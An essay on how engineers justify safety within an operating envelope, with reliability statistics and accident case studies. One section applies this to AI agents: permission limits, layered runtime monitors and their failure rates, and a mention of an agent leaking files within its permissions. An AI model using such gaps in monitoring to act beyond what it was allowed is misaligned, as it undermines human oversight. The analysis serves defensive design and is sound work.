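*Hazard Control Selection and Management Requirements* (2024), from SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California, explains much of this order. Equipment comes before procedures because it works without the workers' cooperation. Passive devices come before active ones because they are more reliable, and preventing an accident comes before limiting its effects. SLAC designates its most important safeguards as "credited controls". Each needs a named owner, independent review before it goes into service, regular testing and, where practical, a design that fails in the safe direction. The laboratory keeps their number small so that staff can give each one proper attention.

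If a safeguard depends on another system, SLAC counts the relevant part of that system as part of the safeguard. For example, a safeguard that shuts a valve when it detects gas also needs power, a working sensor and air pressure to move the valve. An engineer who lists only the valve has overlooked other parts that the real limit depends on.

Whether a monitor works often depends on how much time it has to act. The reactor above shuts down automatically at 350 pounds per square inch below its safety limit. If the pressure rose by 50 pounds per square inch each second, the equipment would have seven seconds to detect the rise and stop it. The fallback also has to be safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a machine that is balancing or carrying a load.

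### Trying the procedure on an AI model

An AI model's deployment configuration is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour in use. Developers can measure and control some of it very well.

| Variable | Can the operator measure it? | Can the operator enforce a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes, if the provider offers fixed versions | Yes, until the provider withdraws the version |
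| Serving software, numerical precision, sampling settings | Yes on the operator's own machines, only partly on a hosted service | Only for the parts the operator controls |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | The wording, yes | The wording, yes, but not the model's obedience to it |
| Tools and permissions | Yes | Yes, with access controls outside the model |
| Network access | Yes | Yes, with a firewall or an isolated machine |
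| Context length (how much text the model receives at once) | Yes, by counting tokens | Yes, by cutting off or rejecting the excess |
| Scaffold, including steps allowed before a human check | Yes | Yes |
| Documents and tool results | Source and size, but not meaning | Source and size only |
| Users' free text | Length and format, but not meaning | Only through filters that can misjudge it |

The last two rows cause most of the problems. A wing that survives 2.5 g will also survive 2 g in otherwise identical conditions, so one severe test covers many milder ones. But a language model may handle a request correctly and fail on a paraphrase, and no scale ranks one as more extreme than the other. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) allows 10^50 sequences of just ten tokens.

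The margin has no obvious meaning for free text either. If tests showed that an assistant began to lose track of its instructions at 100,000 tokens, its operator could cap the context at 50,000, leaving a margin of 50,000 tokens. But an operator who wants to exclude "requests for legal advice" has no such unit for measuring how far a safe question is from an unsafe one. A filter can score each question, but the score measures the filter's confidence, not the distance to a failure.

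Limiting what the model can do therefore makes more sense than limiting what people may say to it. Suppose an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, should never delete customer records. A sentence in the system prompt forbidding deletion is a written procedure, which works only if the model follows it every time. Removing the agent's permission to delete works more like an interlock, because the database rejects the command whatever the model has read. But permissions are coarse, so an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding its permissions.

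The same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on the conditions when it runs. "Restart the server" might be routine at night but cause an outage during a sale. A list of permitted tools doesn't account for these conditions, so someone has to check them too.

### Runtime checks for AI agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose an operational design domain (ODD) for agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define it as a certified subset of the world states that an agent could encounter, covering physical surroundings, sensors, context such as time of day, authorisation, and social rules such as privacy. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The envelope can shrink as conditions worsen.

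Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's request and the rules, before any sensor readings arrive. The second checks the plan against the current state of the building. It blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The third monitors the robot's movements as they happen. The researchers argue that no single layer can do all of this, because the necessary information arrives at different times.

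The point about timing is sound, since nobody can check hours ahead whether a room will be occupied at noon. The claim that three layers are *necessary* is weaker than it sounds because it is hard to refute. If one program performed all the checks at the right moments, Bensalem and colleagues would say it contains the three stages implicitly. It is also less clear what the third layer would do for an agent that only edits files.

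Each layer comes with a probability that it keeps its promise, and a standard inequality combines them. If each holds in 99% of runs, all three hold together in at least 97%, even if their failures are related:

1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97

For an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day, that guarantee still allows an average of 30 daily failures. The guarantee holds only if someone has estimated the 99% correctly for the conditions the agent will meet.

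The three-layer design is a proposal, but Bensalem and colleagues cite test results for narrower tools. AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that a program checks as an agent runs, prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in over 90% of cases. Agent-C, which checks rules about the order of actions, achieved full compliance in simulated retail and airline tasks. Agent Behavioral Contracts caught between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without it missed.

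These results are useful, but the safeguards vary widely in how well they enforce limits. One that lets through up to one unsafe action in ten would be a poor interlock for a machine. Perfect compliance is far better, but it shows only that the agent obeyed the rules in the test. The tests therefore provide evidence about containment but little about the boundary premise, because if the people who wrote the rules drew the boundary in the wrong place, an agent could comply perfectly and still cause harm.

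On AgentSafetyBench, none of the sixteen agents, which lacked such tools, scored above 60% for safety. They averaged 68.4% for the content of their answers but 30.4% for their behaviour. The agents ran on models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. The gap still suggests that a developer who checks only what a model writes will miss much of what can go wrong when it acts.

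Bensalem and colleagues list gradual change during deployment as an unsolved problem, because an agent's environment can drift away from the one in which its ODD was certified. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is stricter about deliberate changes. It limits its claims to one configuration, task, environment and body of evidence, and after a material change nobody may presume that the old evidence still holds. An operator who adds tools every week may find it hard to decide which changes are material.

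## What probability theory says about the argument

How much a change matters to an operational-envelope justification depends largely on what it does to the chance of failure. Engineers can calculate that chance by dividing operation into separate conditions, such as "inside the envelope" and "outside it", and adding up the risk from each:

P(failure) = Σ p(c) × q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of operations in condition c, and q(c) is the chance that the system fails in that condition. The conditions must not overlap and must together cover everything that can happen. An operation can be a flight, a request to a computer or a demand on a safety device.

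### A change of use

Suppose a system fails in one in ten million operations inside its envelope and one in a hundred outside it. If one operation in a million goes outside, the chance of failure per operation is:

0.999999 × 10^-7 + 10^-6 × 10^-2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-7

Now suppose a new customer uses the same system in rougher conditions, so that one operation in a thousand goes outside:

0.999 × 10^-7 + 10^-3 × 10^-2 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-5

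The chance of failure is now about ninety times higher, although the system itself hasn't changed. At a million operations a year, the owner would see ten failures a year instead of one every nine years. Improving the system's performance inside the envelope would hardly help, because 99% of the risk now comes from outside it.

The trigger and boundary premises concern q, since together they imply that the known failure can't happen inside the envelope. The containment premise concerns p, the chance of leaving the envelope, and the persistence premise requires that p and q don't change. Outside the envelope, q is often close to 1, as it was for a 787 generator control unit left on for 248 days. The chance of the known failure is then about the same as p, so the whole argument depends on containment.

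### What a clean record proves

Engineers rarely know q in advance, so they often point to a record of service without failures. If the chance of failure is q, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − q)^N. To find out how large q could plausibly be, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05, so q ≈ ln(20) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

Under the *rule of three*, an engineer who has seen N operations without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per operation is at most about 3 ÷ N. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a claim of one in 1,000. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England put the software-based reactor shutdown system through 5,000 simulated demands to support the same claim (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

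Small samples prove very little. The 1982 rationale for the Shuttle's solid rocket joints cited eighteen tests and flights in which no motor had failed. Eighteen successes rule out only a failure probability above about 15% per motor. The 1,076 successful joints on the Titan rocket give a much lower limit, about 0.3% per joint, but it applies to the Titan's design.

To support a claimed failure rate of 1.1 × 10^-7, the system in the example would need to complete about 27 million operations without a failure. It probably would not, because a system with exactly that failure rate has only a 5% chance of doing so. A system can pass this test reliably only if its true failure rate is much lower than the claimed one.

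The rule also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, that one result doesn't affect the next and that the testers notice every failure. If they miss half the failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 500. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for doubt about whether the results are independent by deriving a more cautious bound.

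The most demanding claims are far out of reach. Airliner rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is not as extravagant as it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how little a feasible test can say about it. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

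t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. To be 50% confident that it will survive the million hours, an observer must have most of that confidence before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer is 46% confident beforehand, and the 1,000-hour test raises this to 50%.

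Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight were one in a billion, testers running one unit would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Their exception is a system that rarely has to act but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same wait falls to 16 days. This shortcut doesn't work for a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more practical for a reactor's shutdown system, which is seldom needed.

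In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt could then be whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the testers could reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

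### Moving the record to a new use

A clean record comes from one operational profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo work out how much of the record survives when the profile changes. Suppose the conditions fall into classes, and the system has passed nᵢ tests in class i, which will make up a share pᵢ of future operations. At 95% confidence, a cautious upper limit on the chance of failure is:

3 × the largest value of pᵢ ÷ nᵢ

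The largest value determines the result because a cautious assessor must assume that any undiscovered fault lies where there has been least testing relative to use.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If future use has the same mix of classes as the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the limit rises to about 51 in 1,000, even though the test results are the same. Passing another 300 tests in that class would bring the limit back to one in 1,000.

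The same thing happens to the system with 27 million clean operations. About 27 of those operations took place outside its envelope. When the new customer raises excursions to one in a thousand, the limit becomes:

3 × 10^-3 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-4

This is a thousand times the old limit, while the actual risk rose only ninetyfold. The limit rose more than the risk because 27 clean excursions can't rule out a failure chance of 11% outside the envelope, while the true chance in the example is 1%. The quickest way to learn more is to deliberately test the system outside its envelope, somewhere safe. With a true failure chance of 1%, 300 such tests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

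If nobody has tested a condition, the assessor has to assume that the system always fails under it, so the only protection is to keep the condition rare.

All of this assumes that only the use has changed. If the system itself changes, q may change too, and the old tests no longer set a limit on it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount. Regaining confidence from operation alone requires another long run without failures.

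This is a severe restriction for AI services. Suppose an operator handles 100,000 requests a week and changes the model, the system prompt or the tools every week. Even a week without failures can't support a claimed failure rate below three in 100,000 for that configuration, and the next change starts the count again. To count requests from before the change, the operator needs some other reason to believe that it didn't affect the relevant behaviour. New tools can also attract new kinds of request, so p and q may change together.

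### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk also depends on the argument behind it. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

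They suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening:

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The result is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. The flaw's contribution would fall to one in a billion only if the chance of a flaw were one in a million.

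Human reasoning is probably not reliable enough to support a one-in-a-billion claim. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also estimate that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of drug administrations, despite having strong reasons to be careful. Neither figure is much evidence of how often engineers misjudge a landing gear, but even an error rate a thousand times lower would be too high for such a claim.

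A flawed argument that gives a middling estimate of a risk could just as easily have overstated it as understated it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and plenty to rise. This applies even more to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40, but nobody could be that sure of having made no mistake, whatever the true risk.

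A better objection is that P(X | not A) is usually a guess, so a critic can make anything look dangerous by choosing a large enough value. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how little reassurance a tiny estimate can give than for producing a better estimate.

Probability theory does show that a second, independent argument would help. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold if the arguments aren't independent, as with the Shuttle hazard analyses that NASA's safety staff copied from the engineers.

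The weakest part of an envelope argument is the assumption that the known trigger is the only one. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a second trigger exists inside the envelope and causes one failure in 1,000 operations. That adds 10^-6 to the risk per operation, about nine times the 1.1 × 10^-7 calculated in the example. Owning many copies of the system doesn't spread this added risk, because if the argument is wrong about one copy, it is wrong about all of them.

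### Two waivers that remove each other's safeguard

Several sound waivers can also add up to an unsafe system. Suppose that stray current reaches an aircraft's rocket in one engine start in 1,000, but fires it only if two independent safeguards are both missing. If crews forget each safeguard one time in a hundred, the chance of an accidental launch is:

10^-3 × 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-7

One office waives the first of two safeguards, and another office waives the second. Each calculates a risk of 10^-5 because it assumes the other safeguard remains. Each calculation is correct on its own, so a reviewer who reads the files one at a time will find nothing wrong, but with both waivers in force the risk is 10^-3.

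In one account of the fire on the US aircraft carrier Forrestal off Vietnam on 29 July 1967, a power surge fired a Zuni rocket from a parked F-4 Phantom as its pilot switched from external to internal power. The rocket hit another aircraft's fuel tank, and the fire and exploding bombs killed 134 people, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire*.

Two safeguards should have kept the current from reaching the rocket. Crews were supposed to leave the launcher's electrical cable, or "pigtail", unplugged until just before take-off, and to leave a safety pin in the firing circuit until seconds before launch. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* reports that crews plugged in the cable and removed the pin early to save time. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that a single weapons loader did both before the Phantom's engines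 started. The pilot didn't know that the pin was out.

So there is reasonably good evidence that both safeguards were gone, but less that each shortcut had been approved because the other safeguard was in place. Naval Safety Command blames waivers and improvised changes to procedure, made under the pressure of combat, and poor communication about them. But it doesn't mention the pin or the cable, and The National Interest calls the early connection unofficial, which suggests that nobody had formally waived that rule. The story of two offices unaware of each other also fits less well if one man took both steps within minutes. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*, the investigators found errors in the safety checks on the rocket but held nobody aboard directly responsible.

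The probability calculation applies regardless of what the paperwork said. A waiver should name the safeguards it depends on, so that anyone who wants to remove one can find out who else relies on it.

### Watching the assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a broader version of this. In her version, engineers would write down the assumptions a system's safety rests on and choose an observable sign that each one is failing or weakening. They would also decide beforehand who will watch for the sign and what that person will do. They would not have to estimate how likely an assumption is to fail, which is often the hardest part of a risk calculation.

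For the 787's generator fault, part of such a list might look like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the counter makes all four units shut down together | Several units enter failsafe mode well before 248 days | Look for another cause |
| The counter takes 248 days to overflow | A software update changes the counter | Recalculate the limit |
| Operators power down every 120 days | An aircraft passes 120 days without a power-down | Power it down and find out why someone missed the date |
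| Corrected software stays installed | A replacement unit arrives with an old version | Update the unit, or bring back the power-downs |

These signs can appear much sooner than failures. In the earlier example, after the change of use, the first excursion would come after about 1,000 operations on average, but the first failure only after about 100,000. An owner who counts excursions could discover the change in time to act. But someone has to treat the excursion as a warning, and experiments on near misses suggest that people may take a harmless one as reassurance.

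The list also covers only assumptions that someone thought to write down. Before the Los Angeles upgrade, a technician would have had no obvious reason to write that the radio system's computers did not count milliseconds. A more general entry, such as "the computers are the ones we tested", would have caught the change without anyone predicting the fault.

### What understanding adds to failure counts

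Many engineers would reply that failure counts were never their main evidence, and that knowing how a system works can justify much more confidence than the 3 ÷ N bound does. The 787 supports them, because any number of failure-free runs shorter than 248 days would have made the generator units look reliable, while an engineer who read the code could have predicted the shutdown. Structural tests support them too, since one severe test of a wing can provide as much evidence as thousands of gentler flights.

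Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of argument and explain when it works. A system that survives more than normal stress should survive normal stress if it behaves smoothly and engineers know what counts as stress. Software usually meets neither condition. A language model, for example, can fail on a paraphrase of a request it handles correctly. Engineers can therefore make strong claims about a wing, or about a counter small enough to read, but much weaker claims about a large program. An AI operator can reasonably be more confident about a short piece of code that blocks a forbidden command than about the model that might issue it.

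Expert judgement without such a mechanism is harder to defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, argues that decision-makers often have no choice but to draw rough probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments. The engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials to consult. The lack of such data is a good reason to listen to experts who warn of a danger, but it doesn't make experts' confidence in a system's safety evidence for a failure rate of one in a billion.

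A good track record adds less confidence than one might expect. Suppose a team's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten. For someone with no prior opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%, chance of success on the next project, which leaves an 8% chance that the system falls short. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

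Standards bodies have largely accepted that testing is not enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Standards therefore also prescribe good engineering practice, which is sensible but leaves open how much confidence the practice justifies. One way to find out would be to record how often software that engineers had "proved" correct was later found to be wrong, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting those figures.

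## Accident investigations where the justification failed

Nobody has kept such a record for operational-envelope justifications either. But when one fails badly enough, investigators reconstruct the reasoning in detail, including who agreed to it and what they had checked. Five well-documented accidents show different ways a reasonable-looking argument can go wrong.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traces the loss to one number conversion in the software of the inertial reference systems, which calculate which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. The value exceeded that limit, the conversion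 failed, and the system shut itself down, as its specification required after any error.

The rocket carried two of these units, but both ran the same software. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer treated the data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

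Engineers had known that a conversion like this could fail. They had checked every operation that might raise an error and found seven variables at risk. Because they aimed to keep the computer's workload under 80%, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

On Ariane 4, the older rocket that used practically the same software, the horizontal-velocity variable could not get near its limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. The persistence premise failed on Ariane 5 because the new rocket followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, which took an ordinary launch outside the old rocket's envelope.

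That description is slightly generous, since it suggests that someone had once checked the boundary properly. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. Contractors at several levels had approved leaving the variables unprotected. But the source code did not directly mention their reasons, and an outside reviewer would have struggled to notice that there was anything to question.

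The conversion served no purpose on Ariane 5. It belonged to a routine that aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the pad. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked. On Flight 501 the routine destroyed the rocket about ten seconds before it was due to switch itself off.

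A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the problem, but the specification left out the trajectory, so the tests did too. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the two real inertial reference units. Engineers had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. Lions accepted that their arguments were technically valid, but objected that they had taken a risk by assuming that separate tests, or service on Ariane 4, had already validated the units for Ariane 5.

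The shutdown rule was itself sound only within an envelope, that of random hardware faults. Switching off a unit with such a fault lets a healthy backup take over, but the backup can't help if both units share a design error. Lions recommended that units like these keep sending their best estimates whatever happens. He also wanted suppliers to declare any restrictions on the use of their equipment, and reviewers to examine the substance of a justification instead of just confirming that someone had done the checks. A declared limit on horizontal velocity would have given the Ariane 5 team a number to compare with their trajectory.

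### Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot anti-missile battery defending the air base there did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery ran.

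After the radar first detects a missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next and ignores everything outside that area, which is called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds with limited precision. GAO does not spell out the arithmetic, but its figures fit a simple explanation. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form. A computer that cuts the fraction off after 23 binary places makes each tick too short by:

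0.1 − (838,860 ÷ 2^23) ≈ 9.54 × 10^-8 seconds

There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so by then the error is:

3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10^-8 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters a great deal against a target as fast as a Scud, as GAO's figures show.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
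| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to Army officials, a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate was off by about five times that amount. (The distances imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere. At the lower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still much too far.)

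The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when it received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Because the error grows at a steady rate, officials could have calculated from those figures that tracking would fail at around 20 hours. They released a correction on 16 February but did not calculate how long a battery could safely run in the meantime. They assumed that the Israelis were unusual in leaving their systems on for eight hours or more.

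On 21 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that meant. Army officials saw no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the Scud attack. Until then, restarting the computer every few hours would have solved the problem, and each restart took no more than 90 seconds.

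The justification therefore relied on an operating limit that was never given as a number. The technicians at Los Angeles had missed a required reset, but the soldiers at Dhahran had no reset rule, so avoiding the failure depended on their happening to switch the system off often enough.

The original assumption had been reasonable. The Army designed the Patriot for Europe, where it would move around to avoid detection, operate for a few hours in each place and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for longer, and their targets were Scuds, which flew two and a half times as fast. The shift is proportional to both speed and running time, so an error that took 50 hours to build up against an aircraft took only 20 against a Scud.

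US commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. The Army found out about the drift only because the Israelis had attached recorders to theirs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model it replaced, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On any given flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single bad sensor could make it push the nose down when it shouldn't.

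Boeing knew that MCAS might activate without cause and tested the effects in a simulator in 2012, when the system could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes two test scenarios. A wind-up turn, in which the pilot progressively tightens a turn, represented the *operational envelope*, a wider range of conditions than airliners usually enter. Level flight represented the *normal flight envelope*.

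Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" in the operational envelope but only "major" in the normal one. A "major" failure is one that might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. KNKT reports that because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not draw up a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis wasn't required either, and KNKT thinks one would have identified the dependence on a single sensor.

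Ordinary flight, in which both crashes began, was one of the two scenarios Boeing assessed. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator NTSB, sets out the assumptions about pilots behind the "major" rating in that scenario. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement, pull back against it without unusual skill or strength, and immediately use the trim switches to take the load off the control column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the stabiliser's motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

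In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The software could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit, although the limit at high speed hardly changed. Boeing kept the old hazard rating because its engineers reasoned that the high-speed case was more dangerous and that their earlier assessment of it still held.

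The KNKT report contradicts itself about what Boeing tested at this point. One passage says that pilots tried the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated it minor, but another says that nobody simulated that movement. The NTSB describes a simulator re-evaluation after the change, which supports the first account but does not prove it.

The stabiliser's speed suggests why the change mattered. According to KNKT, the stabiliser moved 0.81 degrees in three seconds. At that rate, MCAS would reach the original limit in 2.2 seconds, before a pilot who took the assumed three seconds had responded, but would take more than nine seconds to reach the new limit. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but considered them no worse than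 a single one because they expected pilots to cancel each movement fully.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back within two seconds, but MCAS pushed for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. It went on to activate more than 20 times in six minutes. Near the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, although certification rules allow for only 75 pounds, applied briefly with two hands. All 189 people on board died.

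Less than five months later, a similar sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX killed 157 people. On that aircraft the sensors differed by 59 degrees.

In its simulator tests, Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had one problem to recognise, while the airline crews had several alarms at once and, in Lion Air's case, no training on MCAS. The containment premise failed because it depended on the pilots' reactions. The persistence premise had already weakened in 2016, when Boeing made MCAS more powerful but kept its earlier rating.

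The sensor fault also shows that a function meant for rare conditions will not necessarily act rarely. MCAS responded to the measured angle of attack, so a faulty sensor could trigger it by indicating a condition at the edge of the envelope while the aircraft was climbing normally, well inside it.

Boeing knowingly left another fault in the MAX. A cockpit message was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, which about 80% of airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that the message wasn't necessary for safety and scheduled the fix for 2020. KNKT thinks the message would probably have led Lion Air's mechanics to the bad sensor. It also faulted Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and a Florida company that supplied a component, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's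 devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

### Apollo 13

In March 1970, about three weeks before the launch of Apollo 13, technicians at the Kennedy Space Center were emptying the spacecraft's oxygen tanks after a rehearsal, and one tank would not empty normally. After the accident, NASA's Apollo 13 Review Board concluded that a loosely fitted fill tube inside the tank had probably slipped out of place, perhaps when workers jarred the tank at the contractor's plant. Gas escaped through the gap this left instead of pushing the liquid out.

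Officials from NASA and its contractors discussed whether to fly with the tank. The crew would not use the fill tube in space. Even if the loose tube caused a short circuit in the tank's quantity gauge, the officials expected the short to release too little energy to cause harm. Replacing the tank would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged other equipment. After a further test showed that the tank could still be filled, the officials accepted the tank.

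As far as anyone knows, they were right about the tube. The damage occurred when the technicians emptied the tank by running its electric heaters for about eight hours to boil off the oxygen.

Each heater had a thermostatic switch that was supposed to cut the power if the temperature rose above about 80°F. The 1962 specification called for 28 volts, the spacecraft's supply voltage. In 1965 the main contractor, North American, changed the specification so that ground crews could run the heaters at 65 volts and pressurise the tanks faster. Beech Aircraft, which made the tanks, did not change the switches to match, and neither NASA nor North American noticed.

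The higher voltage drives about 2.3 times as much current through the same heater, and the heat rises with the square of the voltage:

(65 ÷ 28)² ≈ 5.4

A closed switch could carry the larger current, but when one opened at 65 volts, electricity could arc across the gap between the separating contacts and weld them together. In normal ground work, the cold oxygen kept the switches cool, so they stayed closed. During the long boil-off they warmed up, started to open and welded shut. The heater assembly then probably reached about 1,000°F in places, which ruined the Teflon insulation on nearby fan wires.

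Nearly 56 hours into the flight, the crew switched on the fans to stir the oxygen. The damaged wires short-circuited, the insulation caught fire and the tank burst. The three astronauts got home by using the lunar module as a lifeboat.

The tank had two weaknesses, the fill tube and the switches, and only the fill tube had a justification. That argument described the tank as it was before the boil-off, and its persistence premise failed because the workaround changed the tank. Many of the officials who approved it did not know how long the heaters had been on. The switches had a compatibility problem that nobody had found, because no qualification or acceptance test made them open under load at 65 volts. They had a safe record on the ground only because they had never had to open.

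The boil-off broke no rule for operating the heaters. The heater current should have dropped when the switches opened, so the ground crew could have seen the problem, but nobody was checking the current for that purpose.

### Challenger

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

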